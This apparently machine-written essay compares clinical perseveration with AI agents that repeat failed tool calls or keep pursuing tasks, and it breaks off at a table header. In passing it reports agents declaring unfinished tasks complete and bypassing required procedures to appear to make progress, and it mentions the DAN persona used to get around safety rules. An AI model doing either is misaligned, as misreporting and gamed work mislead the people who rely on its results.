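# What human perseveration disorders suggest about how AI agents let go of a goal

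## What perseveration is, and what letting go of a goal requires

Perseveration is repeating or continuing a response, activity or rule after it has stopped being appropriate. Doctors see it mostly in people with brain damage, dementia or movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Engineers now report similar behaviour in AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. Agents sometimes repeat a call that has just failed, or keep working on an impossible task. If the same kind of process causes both, a century of clinical research may help engineers build agents that stop when they should. But if only the behaviour is similar, the comparison could lead engineers to the wrong fix.

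*Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes*, by the Soviet neuropsychologist Luria (1965), describes a 42-year-old factory worker with a massive tumour at the base of both frontal lobes. She could draw a small circle, but when the examiner asked for only one, her hand kept making circles and she could not stop it. She understood the request and could carry out fairly complicated sequences of movement, but she had trouble once a movement was under way.

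*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes similar behavior in embodied agents, models that move a body through an environment and handle objects in it. Some put the objects in the state the task required, then kept issuing movement commands until they ran out of steps, without ever reporting that they had finished. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, ran out of steps without a report in 66.1% of its episodes.

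### Three kinds of perseveration

Neisser introduced the term "perseveration" in 1895. According to Lamar and Libon's *Perseveration* (2018), it referred to a single deficit, never identified, that supposedly underlay disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage). Ten years later Liepmann divided perseveration into three types. In tonic perseveration, a person cannot let go of an action, and goes on gripping a hand after shaking it. In clonic perseveration, the person keeps repeating the action, as the factory worker did with her circles. In intentional perseveration, an old response comes back when a new question calls for a new one. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri (2022), in *We Move or Are We Moved?*, still found no agreement on how to classify perseveration.

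A later scheme, which Sandson and Albert proposed in 1984, has three types: recurrent, stuck-in-set and continuous.

Recurrent perseveration is the return of an earlier response. Luria's second patient, a woman of 56 with a tumour in the rear part of the frontal lobes, correctly repeated the words "house, night". When the examiner went on to "window, cat", she answered "window" and then "night". The typical patients are people with aphasia, who make more of these errors than healthy people or people with damage to the right hemisphere, according to *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* (Niki, Maruyama and colleagues, 2014). Liepmann called this type intentional, but "recurrent" is a better name because the patient often intends something else. *Perseveration happens!* (2007) describes people with aphasia who consciously aim at the right word and are surprised when the old one comes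 out.

In stuck-in-set perseveration, a person keeps following a rule or way of responding that no longer fits the task. Psychologists call this rule or way of responding a set. Set-shifting means switching to a different set when feedback shows that the current one no longer works. *Multi-plasticities*, a book chapter on perseveration and habit, describes a patient who had been drawing a human face and then put human features on a cat. The patient carried over the way of drawing rather than repeating a particular pencil stroke. Psychologists usually provoke this type of perseveration with card-sorting tests in which the rule changes without warning. It is common in Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the brain's dopamine system is involved.

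In continuous perseveration, an action goes on too long. The circles are one example, and flowers with ever more petals are another. Patients who show it typically have damage to the right hemisphere. Niki and colleagues asked 15 people to draw a human figure after surgeons had removed tumours around the right insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Eight drew hands with six or more fingers. Four of those eight had also done the drawing before surgery, and none had drawn extra fingers then. The researchers suspected a fault in attention to the body, and were not certain that this was perseveration in the full sense because the patients showed little perseveration in other tasks.

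The types overlap. Luria's second patient drew a square on request and then kept drawing squares when the examiner wanted a circle or a cross, which could count as an old response returning or as a rule held too long. Luria's own division is cruder and perhaps more useful for thinking about machines. The factory worker had an intact plan of action but kept repeating a movement, whereas the second patient could stop her hand but kept following the old plan.

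### Habit, stereotypy and determination

Healthy people perseverate too. Ramage, Bayles and colleagues (1999) gave healthy people tasks that bring out perseveration in patients, and 4% of their responses were perseverative, with no effect of age or sex. So clinical perseveration is an extreme form of something ordinary, and distinguishing it from other kinds of repetition takes some care.

*Multi-plasticities* distinguishes perseveration from habit. A habit forms over a long time, depends on a familiar cue, and may help or hinder what the person now wants. Perseveration always conflicts with the person's present goal, needs no stable cue, and usually lasts for seconds or minutes. In an experiment the chapter cites, rats given a dopamine-like drug during long training made more responses that earned nothing, but their behavior still changed when the reward lost value, which would not have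 happened if they had been acting out of habit.

Stereotypies are repeated movements with no goal, such as leg shaking or hair twirling. The person performs them in the same form on many occasions, and a distraction will interrupt them. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri suggest testing for perseveration in movement by checking whether an examiner can trigger it, either by moving the patient's arm or by asking the patient to draw a single loop, and whether it continues after the cue ends.

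Ordinary determination is the hardest behaviour to tell apart from perseveration by watching. *The roles of persistence and perseveration in psychopathology* (Serpell, Waller and colleagues, 2009) defines persistence as the ability to keep going towards a goal when the task is difficult or drawn out, and perseveration as the tendency to continue a behaviour even when it "ceases to be effective or rewarding". The difference therefore depends partly on the situation as well as the person. Someone who rings the same number ten times is persistent if the line is busy and perseverating if it has been disconnected, and an onlooker who doesn't know whether the line still works can't tell which.

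### Repeating without noticing, and repeating while knowing better

A compulsion is an action that someone repeats despite unwanted consequences, often while knowing that it is excessive. The standard example is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which a person washes, checks or counts to relieve distress from intrusive thoughts (obsessions).

Huntington's disease makes a good contrast. This inherited disease kills nerve cells, early on in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in movement and habit formation. *Psychiatrische Symptome der Huntington-Krankheit* (Mühlbäck, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes patients who ask the same question, go to the toilet or smoke many times in a row, sometimes for hours. The family suffers from this more than the patient does. *Using a Clinical Formulation to Understand Psychological Distress* notes that people with Huntington's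 do not always see the behaviour as abnormal or try to resist it. The *International Guidelines for the Treatment of Huntington's Disease* describe true obsessions as uncommon and perseveration as very common, particularly in the middle and later stages. In one study that followed patients for about five years, the share who perseverated rose from roughly 30% to 75%.

That figure comes from a review, *Obsessive-Compulsive and Perseverative Behaviors in Huntington’s Disease*, which proposes that awareness is probably the best way to tell the two conditions apart. Someone with OCD usually realises that the ritual is excessive, whereas someone who perseverates is not fully aware of repeating a behaviour and may feel no distress.

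The line between compulsion and perseveration can shift within one person. Some carriers of the Huntington's gene have compulsive symptoms before the movement disorder begins. As its onset approached, relatives and friends rated these symptoms as worse than the carriers did. The review takes this as a possible sign of fading insight, which would turn a compulsion into a perseveration while the behaviour stayed much the same. *¿Compulsion or perseveration?* (Ruiz Moliner, Pérez Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a similarly unclear case, a 54-year-old woman who had been treated for OCD for 35 years. Her repetitive behaviour had increased, but she now reported no obsessive ideas, and her doctors had to consider whether she was developing dementia.

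Specialists also disagree on whether OCD proper is more common in people with Huntington's than in other people. Mühlbäck and colleagues say it is not. The review reports that it is, although one study found no difference when it compared gene carriers with relatives who lacked the gene. Either way, two people can repeat the same act for hours even though only one of them can see that something is wrong.

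### The steps of letting go

Goal disengagement is the withdrawal of effort and commitment from a goal that is finished, unreachable, worthless or cancelled. It involves several operations, and one can fail while the others work:

1. notice that something has changed;
2. judge that the goal, or the present method, has failed or is no longer needed;
3. withhold the next action;
4. release the goal, so that it no longer steers what comes later;
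5. take up another goal or method.

These five steps are parts of an analysis, not places in the brain, and in practice they overlap. Still, different patients seem to fail at different steps. The people who drew six-fingered hands were surprised when the examiner pointed to the fingers, so they failed first at noticing. When the examiner asked the factory worker for two taps, she tapped many more. She could repeat the instruction, and when asked whether she had followed it, she answered, "I do everything correctly." Luria writes that she did not notice the extra taps, though it is hard to rule out that she heard them and failed to compare them with what she had meant to do.

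In OCD the first two steps often work, but the person acts anyway. The same seems true of the patient with aphasia who knows which word to say.

Luria's second patient shows why letting go of a goal differs from withholding an action. She had got stuck on writing letters. When the examiner asked her to copy a triangle, she wrote letters again, said "Not that", and then produced another row of letters. The examiner spent thirty minutes on other observations before returning to the triangle. This time she began to write letters, or whorls resembling letters, around its outline. The half-hour break had not removed whatever was producing the letters. In other tests she stopped moving altogether after a few trials, but did not take up anything else.

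Agents can also fail at particular steps, though the strongest current models often get through all five. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot tasks, recorded how failed runs ended. In one run, GPT-6 Astra lowered a block into a box, but the block did not settle into its cell. The agent repeatedly tried to grasp it again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave up in 44%. In the other 56%, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped too early and declared the task complete, apparently because it misjudged the final state in the camera images, which is an error at the second step. The benchmark's step limit ended no more than 4% of any model's failed runs, so endless repetition was rare in these runs.

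Engineers' labels for agents' failures usually don't show which step went wrong. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models working at a command line, has a category for agents that act beyond a reasonable stopping point, whether they have already succeeded or the attempt has proved futile. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a narrower category for agents that keep reasoning or calling tools after giving their final answer. Both categories describe an outcome that could occur because nothing in the agent's input showed that the task was over, or because the input did show it and the agent continued anyway.

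### Where an agent can hold a goal

The weights of an AI agent's model are the billions of numbers that training has fixed and that normally stay the same throughout a run. They determine how likely the model is to produce any given piece of text next. The context is the text the model reads before each step, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and can end the run. Many developers also train by reward, which means they have the model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

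A goal can be in more than one of these. It is easiest to inspect when it is written in the context, as an instruction, a to-do list or a summary of progress. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how, while its model was playing a Pokémon video game, false statements about the game got into the written goals and the summary, which the model used to understand its situation at every later step. The errors often took a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model could become fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals. Deleting the false lines would have removed that source of the fixation at once, but Luria had no comparable option with his patients.

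The context can also hold too little. It has a maximum length, and a harness may replace older text with a summary when the context fills up. In *Terminal-World* (2026), this happened on tasks that needed a lot of trial and error, and the agent lost the detailed record of what it had already done. An agent may then propose a "new" approach that is logically the same as one that failed earlier, a pattern for which *Blind Spots* has a category. A person with a severe memory disorder might do the same even if their ability to let go were intact. But a complete record doesn't always prevent repetition, since *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that seeing a failed call in the context can lead small models to repeat it.

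A goal in the weights is harder to find. If training rewarded finished tasks but not honest reports of failure, the model may have acquired a general tendency towards finishing that no sentence in its context expresses, so deleting text would not remove it. The harness can also keep a goal going with no contribution from the model. A program that resends the task until a test passes will keep the agent working however often the model replies that the task is impossible.

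### Fixed means and fixed ends

Being stuck on a method differs from being stuck on a goal. Suppose a man's key won't turn in his front door. If he keeps turning it for an hour while the back door is open, he is stuck on a method. If he tries the back door, then a window, and finally picks up a brick, even though the new owner has told him he no longer lives there, he is stuck on a goal. In the second case he would do fairly well on a test of set-shifting, because he switches methods readily.

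An agent that repeats a failed call word for word resembles the man with the key. The Pokémon player was at times closer to the man with the brick, because errors in its context could lead it to adopt the strategy of having all its own Pokémon faint. Task-fixation, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task when it should stop, ask or report failure, can take either form.

Something is a fixed means only in relation to a particular goal. Finding an item in a game, for example, is a means of getting past an obstacle, but it is also the end that many smaller moves serve. Some cases are unclear even when the goal is specified. A person with OCD who washes to feel clean seems to have a fixed means to an end they never reach, but on habit theories of the disorder, the washing no longer depends on any end.

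When a task was too complex, the model in *Terminal-World* sometimes bypassed the required procedure, so it appeared to make progress without doing the task as specified. This could be called flexible, but the model may also have dropped the user's goal and kept the goal of having something finished to submit.

The two kinds of fixation call for different remedies. Telling an agent to try something else makes sense when it is stuck on one way of reaching a goal. If it is stuck on a goal it should give up, the same advice gives it more ways to keep pursuing that goal.

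## How to tell a shared mechanism from a resemblance

An agent that keeps repeating a failed call looks a little like Luria's factory worker drawing circle after circle, but the likeness is only a reason to look for a shared mechanism. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) set out what a researcher would have to find to show that there is one. They were responding to studies that call language models anxious, addicted or helpless, and to a proposal to try psychological treatments on models before testing them on patients. Their standard applies equally well to perseveration.

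Someone who says that a machine's state matches a human process is making three claims, and Schulz and Scheuber ask for separate evidence for each. The first is that the machine's history changed the machine (the cause criterion). The second is that only a process people share explains the change (the alternatives criterion). The third is that this process is the one the researcher named, rather than another that would look the same from outside (the correspondence criterion).

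### Comparing identical copies

To tell whether an injury changed a patient, doctors have to compare the patient with their own past or with other people, because nobody can copy a person. Engineers can copy a model exactly, give only one copy an experience, and then run both copies many times. The repeated runs are needed because a model's output is partly random, so even identical copies can act differently. Any consistent difference between the two must come from the experience. This comparison is central to the cause criterion.

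Comparing a trained copy with an untouched one doesn't show which part of the experience mattered, though. In an earlier experiment, Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, so the number of rewards couldn't explain the difference.

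Researchers also need to know whether the change is in the context or the weights, which they can test by starting a new conversation. If the change disappears, it depended on text in the context, and if it survives, it is in the weights. Schulz and Scheuber compare the temporary kind to amphetamine psychosis, which can look exactly like paranoid schizophrenia but clears up within days of stopping the drug. An agent that stops repeating itself as soon as someone clears its context seems more like a patient with amphetamine psychosis than one with a damaged frontal lobe.

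### Why training text is a problem

Animals that have received shocks they could not escape often later fail to escape shocks when they can. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have long used it as a model of depression. A rat cannot have learned its passivity from descriptions of depression, but a language model could have, because developers train models on text that includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts. A model may behave like a patient simply because such text usually continues that way. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation, and for language models it is the most important explanation to exclude under the alternatives criterion.

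Their main example is a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard twenty-item anxiety questionnaire. With the questionnaire alone, GPT-4 scored in the range that means little or no anxiety in people. When the researchers placed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, before the questionnaire, the score rose into the high range. Adding a relaxation text after the story brought the score partway down. The University of Zurich announced in a press release that such models, "like humans, respond to therapy". But anyone who has read a few questionnaires could guess how a frightened person would fill one in, and how the answers would change after a relaxation exercise.

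Schulz and Scheuber test that doubt with what they call a forecast. The experimenter shows the input to at least two models from developers other than the tested model's, tells them what the experiment will measure, and asks them to predict the result. Each model makes one prediction for a person who has read the input and another for a model that has, under several different wordings. The experimenter also asks whether the forecasting models already know the study, and decides in advance how close a prediction must come to count as a match. The models must come from other developers because a copy of the tested model would share its weights, so a correct prediction might just be the same model giving the same answer twice.

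If the forecasts get the direction and rough size of the effect right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from extrapolation. That result doesn't rule out the state, since a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts are wrong and the effect recurs in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to investigate the model's internals.

The forecasts were right for GPT-4's "anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all said they did not know the study, and all three predicted how far a person's score would rise after the trauma stories and fall after the relaxation texts. They did not reproduce the score for every individual text. They also missed that a vacuum-cleaner manual, meant to be neutral, had lowered the score in the original study, though this did not happen again when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment. When Schulz and Scheuber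 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, its score repeatedly fell further after relaxation than any model had predicted. They treat this as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence that the model was anxious.

The proposal to test treatments on models has the same problem. Jakob Kather, one of the researchers behind the proposal, said in a TU Dresden announcement (2026) that the work makes new kinds of experiment possible. His team had induced "sadness" and "anxiety" in several models, then used a mindfulness exercise to lower the models' ratings of these states. But the exercise also cut the ratings by more than half in models in which the team had induced neither state.

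*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) argues against this kind of deflationary explanation. It describes models, including Grok and Gemini, that answered dozens of therapy questions with consistent, trauma-like stories about their own training. It argues that "just role-play" is no longer an adequate description and proposes the term "synthetic psychopathology", though it doesn't claim that the models are conscious or traumatised. But consistency is weak evidence against role-play, because a model that had settled into one story about itself would also be consistent. The stories also closely followed the structure of human therapy sessions, as one would expect from extrapolation.

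### When the change is in the weights

A forecast needs an input that the other models can read, and training by reward leaves no such text behind, so Schulz and Scheuber propose a different control, the told copy. The experimenter puts the training examples, or a description of the training history, in the context of the model as it was before training. If the told copy then behaves like the trained model, reading about the history was enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, but it can use such descriptions on some other task, then training had an effect that the description did not.

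Telling and training can have different effects in people too. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, one group received a shock after seeing a face, another watched someone else receive the shock, and a third only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups later showed the same fear response to the face, measured through the skin. When the face appeared too briefly to see consciously, only the group that had just heard about the shock stopped responding.

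Schulz and Scheuber admit that a told copy is weaker evidence than a missed forecast, because text in the context may not work in the same way as training on that text. A told copy also doesn't rule out that rewards have strengthened a persona, a character the model learned from text. They cite a model that developers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning then more often named characters such as DAN, a persona users invented to get around safety rules. To test whether a persona is responsible, a researcher has to intervene on the persona itself, for example by removing the internal feature that carries it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

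Repetition in agents is in one way an easier case than anxiety, because it follows from what the agent's own calls return, without anyone having to tell the agent a story about brain damage. But those calls and their results are also text in the agent's context, so the agent may repeat a call simply because it tends to continue repetitive text. A second model could be given the same record and asked to predict the next step. If it predicted another identical call, that tendency might be enough to explain the repetition.

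### Setting theories of the human process against each other

Even if a change in a machine passes all these checks, it must still match one theory of the human process better than it matches rival theories. This requirement is the correspondence criterion.

Learned helplessness shows why it is hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour. For decades, most psychologists thought that animals given shocks they couldn't control stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Another theory was that passivity is the default response to long-lasting shocks, and that animals with some control over the shocks learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until 2005, when Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. Under the older theory, these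 rats should have been fine, because their actions had made a difference. Instead, a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. Maier and Seligman, who had first described learned helplessness, came to accept that passivity is the default.

A researcher can run the same kind of test on a machine, and Schulz and Scheuber sketch one for compulsivity. The test requires parts that the researcher can silence separately, which today's language models rarely have because their internal representations overlap. Even a clear match would show only that a certain computation is enough to produce the behaviour in that machine. It would provide no evidence about serotonin or genes, and finding out whether people work the same way would still require research on people.

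### What 43 studies tested

Schulz and Scheuber applied the three criteria to 43 published studies that either used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. The studies did fairly well on the cause criterion. Eleven met it fully and 25 met it partly. Those 25 had usually compared identical copies but recorded only a questionnaire score.

None of the studies of machines trained on text had excluded extrapolation, but Schulz and Scheuber introduced the forecast and the told copy in the same article, so earlier researchers could hardly have used them. A more serious problem is that in thirteen studies, the data themselves supported some explanation other than a shared process. In twelve of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. In one study of "gambling addiction", chatbots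 bet on a losing slot machine, and half of the instructions mentioned that the machine might have hidden patterns. The reasoning that the researchers scored as an illusion of control was most common with those instructions.

Three of the 43 studies tested a theory of a human disorder against rival theories, and none produced a clear answer. One of them was Schulz's own experiment with paired copies, which did not include a told copy.

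In 27 of the 43 studies, nobody has tested whether extrapolation explains the induced state, and seven studies induced no state. The remaining nine induced real changes that extrapolation can't explain, either because the machine had never learned from text or because every condition received the same input, but nobody has matched these changes to a human process. The counts may change because two language models coded the studies and no person has checked their coding, though the models agreed on how to classify 41 of them.

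In practice, an agent would get stuck through the outcomes of its own actions, but only six studies produced a state purely this way, and only two of those used language models.

### Psychiatric labels as a catalogue of faults

Many people who use psychiatric words for machines want names for things that go wrong and make no claim about mechanism. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) pointed to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which gives doctors a common language and standard criteria. The most elaborate catalogue so far is *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), which lists 32 "disorders" of AI and states that the comparison with mental illness is an analogy. It defends the labels on practical grounds, arguing that psychiatry has long experience of sorting odd behaviour into patterns and that a shared vocabulary could help engineers recognise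 a fault, anticipate new ones and choose a remedy.

Watson and Hessami tested whether people apply their diagnostic labels consistently. They gave twelve people twenty short descriptions of real incidents, each with three possible diagnoses, and on average the raters chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Two raters who called themselves experts reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. So people can apply the labels fairly consistently, at least when the 32 options have been narrowed to three. Some of the choices were easy. One incident was a caching fault that let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the options were leaking data between sessions, lying about one's reasoning and hiding one's abilities. The study did not compare the labels with plain descriptions or test whether a diagnosis helped anyone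 fix a problem.

In Watson and Hessami's catalogue, the entry closest to perseveration is "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", in which an AI gets stuck in repetitive reasoning loops. They suggest that one cause is training that over-rewards thoroughness. Their examples include ChatGPT apologising endlessly, and they offer the label as a possible diagnosis for Auto-GPT, an early agent program that repeated redundant tasks when users left it running. But a loop can also be caused by the context or the harness, and the catalogue has a separate disorder for imitating disturbed human behaviour from the training text. Someone who sees only the loop can't tell which explanation is right.

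*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) uses the word "perseveration" itself, in describing a robot finding its way across a grid. A "perseveration loop" is a short cycle of positions that brings the robot no closer to its goal. In the simplest example, each square has a "fear" value and the robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest one. From square A, with a value of 0.1, the robot moves to B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours are both at 0.4, so the robot returns to A and keeps moving between the two squares forever.

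Howard's detector raises an alarm when the robot keeps returning to the same squares in a cycle of three or fewer and its average progress is close to zero. Average progress is (*d*₀ − *d*_H)/*H*, where *d*₀ and *d*_H are the robot's distances from the goal at the start and end of the last *H* steps. An engineer could adapt this sensible design to an agent's tool calls without knowing any neurology. The design supports the claim that a catalogue helps people to spot faults, though Howard doesn't report testing it on such a loop. The only fault in the article's simulation was a "phobia", in which the robot took twelve moves to reach food ten moves away because it avoided squares with bad associations.

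Two problems that share a name can need opposite remedies. Howard's robot loops because its rule takes no account of where it has just been. The fix is to stop it from undoing its last move and commit it to several steps in one direction. Luria's second patient had trouble letting go. Her earlier letters came back even after a break of half an hour, so more commitment to what she had been doing would hardly have helped her.

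*M-CARE* (2026), which classifies 20 cases of abnormal AI behaviour, draws a similar lesson from the history of medicine. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by their timing. Malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart can all cause a fever that comes and goes, but they need different treatments. *M-CARE* therefore sorts faults by cause. A fault that comes from the instructions may only need a better prompt, while a fault in the model itself may need further training. *Model Medicine* (2026) instead borrows the checklist format that American psychiatrists adopted in 1980 to make diagnoses more reliable. Checklists can get two engineers to agree on a name for a fault, but faults with the same name may still have different causes.

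### Three questions for each comparison

Anyone who sets a human disorder beside an agent's fault can ask:

1. **Is the behaviour the same?** Repetition alone is too broad. What matters is what sets it off, what ends it, and whether the person or agent can report that something is wrong.
2. **Is the computation the same?** A computation here means the steps that turn inputs into behaviour. Before accepting a match, a researcher has to exclude extrapolation from text, as well as duller causes in the context or the harness.
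3. **Does it respond in the same way to matching interventions?** The most informative interventions are those on which rival theories of the human disorder disagree, and whose results a reader of the literature could not have predicted.

A machine process is a real analogue of the human one if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes. If only the behaviour matches, the human disorder may still suggest what engineers should look for.

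## Repeating an action that has just failed

A person with aphasia may correctly name a picture of a fork and then call the next picture, a camera, a fork as well. This error is called recurrent perseveration. In *The use of cueing to alleviate recurrent verbal perseverations*, Corbett, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2007) cite a study that used three speaking tasks. In that study, 83% of people with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but understand little, made at least one such error, as did 50% of people with Broca's aphasia, who speak slowly and with effort.

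Corbett and colleagues tested LS, a 71-year-old retired mechanic whose stroke had damaged much of the left side of his brain. He spoke fluently and could repeat words, but his comprehension was very poor. When the researchers showed him 64 pictures, he named 8% correctly and repeated an earlier response for 39%. A word could come back after as many as 40 other pictures, although the average gap was about eight.

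### Why the old word comes back

Researchers generally agree that words compete, and that the person repeats the old word because it has the highest activation, meaning it is the readiest to be spoken. They disagree about why. The old word may stay active for too long after the person says it, or the brain may not inhibit it as a healthy brain would. Alternatively, the old word may fade normally, but the new picture may activate its own name so weakly that even a faint trace of the old word is stronger.

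The effects of repetition give some support to the idea that the old word stays too active. When LS saw the same pictures several times, perseverations rose from 49% of his errors on the first showing to 71% on later ones. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* describes a similar rise in two groups of patients. But repeating a word would also give it an advantage over a weakly activated competing word, so this evidence doesn't rule out the third explanation. A pause between pictures didn't help LS, as it should have if slow fading were the whole problem. About 70% of his errors were perseverations whether the next picture came immediately or after five seconds.

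The case for failed inhibition comes partly from people with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people choose between competing words. In *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory*, patients learned one list of word pairs and then another in which the same first word had a new partner. Someone who had wrongly answered "balloon" to "party" on the first list might give the same wrong answer on the second. Patients did this more than healthy people when the words were related in meaning. Neither group did it much with unrelated words, and the groups did not clearly differ with pictures. So a failure to hold back old answers may explain some perseveration, but the effect depends on the material.

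The best-supported explanation is that the new word is only weakly activated. Cohen and Dehaene (1998), in *Competition Between Past and Present*, analysed the naming errors of three patients with damage at different stages between seeing an object and saying its name. One patient repeated whole words, another single speech sounds, and the third visual features of earlier pictures. In all three, the chance that an error repeated something from an earlier trial fell exponentially with the number of trials in between. Cohen and Dehaene proposed that every stage keeps some fading activity from previous trials, which new input normally overrides, and that this old activity drives the response when damage cuts off the input.

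This explanation predicts that strengthening the new word should help, even if nothing is done about the old one. Corbett and colleagues tested this by giving LS the beginning of a sentence, such as "I ate my dinner with a knife and …", just before a picture of a fork. His accuracy rose from 2% to 24%, and perseverations fell from 40% of his errors to 19%. Hearing the first sound of a written word before reading it cut perseverations from 62% of errors to 30%. A word related in meaning, such as "table" before "stool", did not help, perhaps because it activated several rivals at once.

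Misleading sentences also reduced perseveration. When LS heard "I opened the lock with the …" before seeing a picture of a camera, he often finished the sentence instead of naming the picture. He was still wrong, but he repeated old words less, because any strong alternative could displace them. Corbett and colleagues think his deeper problem was poor control over which meanings and words became active, and that the sentences provided some of that control. Failed inhibition may therefore have contributed alongside weak activation, but we can't tell from one patient how much each contributes.

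### When having started is a reason to continue

Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, offers a different kind of explanation, based on active inference. On this theory, people choose actions by inferring what they are going to do, much as they infer what they are looking at. Two things make a plan more probable. The first is how well it fits what the person has already seen, heard and felt. The second is how good its future results are likely to be, including anything the person might learn. In simplified form:

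probability of a plan ∝ exp(fit with past evidence + expected value of future results)

In Parr's example, a patient is asked to copy three claps. Once the patient starts, the sight, sound and feel of clapping are all evidence for the plan "I am clapping". After the third clap, the expected results of stopping should outweigh that evidence. Suppose the past evidence favours continuing by 2 units and the expected results favour stopping by 5. The difference of 3 makes stopping about twenty times as probable as continuing, since exp(3) is about 20. If frontal damage removes the patient's ability to predict results, only the 2 units remain, and continuing becomes about seven times as probable as stopping.

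Parr presents no patient data for this explanation, but it fits the link between perseveration and the frontal lobes. In *Disentangling the Neuroanatomical Correlates of Perseveration from Unilateral Spatial Neglect*, Kleinman, DuBois and colleagues (2013) tested 87 people within a day of a stroke on the right side of the brain, and 40 of them went back to targets they had already marked. After allowing for stroke size and neglect (failure to notice one side of space), they found that only damage to part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex predicted these repeated marks. But a failure of inhibition could produce the same link. Parr's explanation fits Luria's factory worker, who could not stop drawing circles, better than it fits LS. A word that returns after eight other pictures is no longer an action in progress, so there is little current evidence for continuing it.

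### Why small agents repeat a failed call

When an agent's tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and ask the model to continue. The error should make the model less likely to repeat the call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested this on six small language models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Gumaan tested the models in two environments. One was a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and sending messages. The other, used with only three of the models, involved writing short Python programs and returned the real error output. In both, Gumaan took a correct action and broke it in a specific way, such as misspelling a tool's name or reversing a comparison in a program, so every model faced the same mistakes. Gumaan then calculated the probability each model gave to the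 broken action before and after its failure was added to the context, rather than having the models generate actions themselves.

The difference is the *corrective gain*:

*G* = log *P*(*a* | *C*) − log *P*(*a* | *C* + *a* + error)

Here *a* is the action that failed, *C* is the context before the attempt, and *P* is the probability that the model writes *a* next. The gain is positive if recording the failure made a repeat less likely, as the harness's designers intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely.

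The gain was negative for every model, and on at least 90% of the individual test cases for each model in the office. There it averaged −17.38 nats for a whole call, or −1.03 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so each token of the failed call became, on average, about 2.8 times as likely (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). Gumaan describes this as a change in the odds, which is nearly the same for a token that was unlikely to begin with. The factor compounds, so a call of ten tokens becomes about 30,000 times as likely.

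The starting probabilities behind that number were often tiny, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong in other ways. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Gumaan also checked how often a model would produce the failed call word for word if it always chose its most likely next token. This never happened before the failure and happened in 19% of cases afterwards. The rise in probability was general, but actual repeats depended heavily on the model. Nearly all of them came from three models in one family, SmolLM2, and two of the other three models never repeated the call.

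To find out what caused the change, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. This splits the effect into two terms:

−*G* = copying term + meaning term

copying term = log *P*(*a* | *C* + *a* + neutral reply) − log *P*(*a* | *C*)

meaning term = log *P*(*a* | *C* + *a* + error) − log *P*(*a* | *C* + *a* + neutral reply)

The copying term measures the effect of having the call's text in the context. The meaning term measures the added effect of marking the call as a failure. If the models had acted on the error, the meaning term would have been strongly negative. In the office tasks, the copying term made up 83% of the total, and the meaning term was small and slightly positive, perhaps because the error message mentioned the tool and the faulty argument again. In the programming tasks, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the models made some use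 of the error output, but the copying term was far larger.

Other comparisons also suggested that the text of the failed call contributes to the repetition. Shortening the error message, or adding a hint that named the right argument, made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message made a repeat more likely by 0.71 nats, and a second identical failure added 3.33 nats.

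A plausible mechanism is the *induction head*, a component of a language model that finds an earlier match for the text the model has just written and makes whatever followed it more likely. Once the model has written the first few tokens of a call, an induction head can find the same tokens in the failed call and promote the rest, one token at a time. Gumaan cites earlier research on induction heads but measured only the models' output, so the experiment can't confirm that they caused the repetition.

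### What stops the repetition

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 office tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each. The model always chose its most likely next token. The table compares six ways of handling a failed call. A run counted as ending in a loop if the model used all its steps and had repeated an action.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
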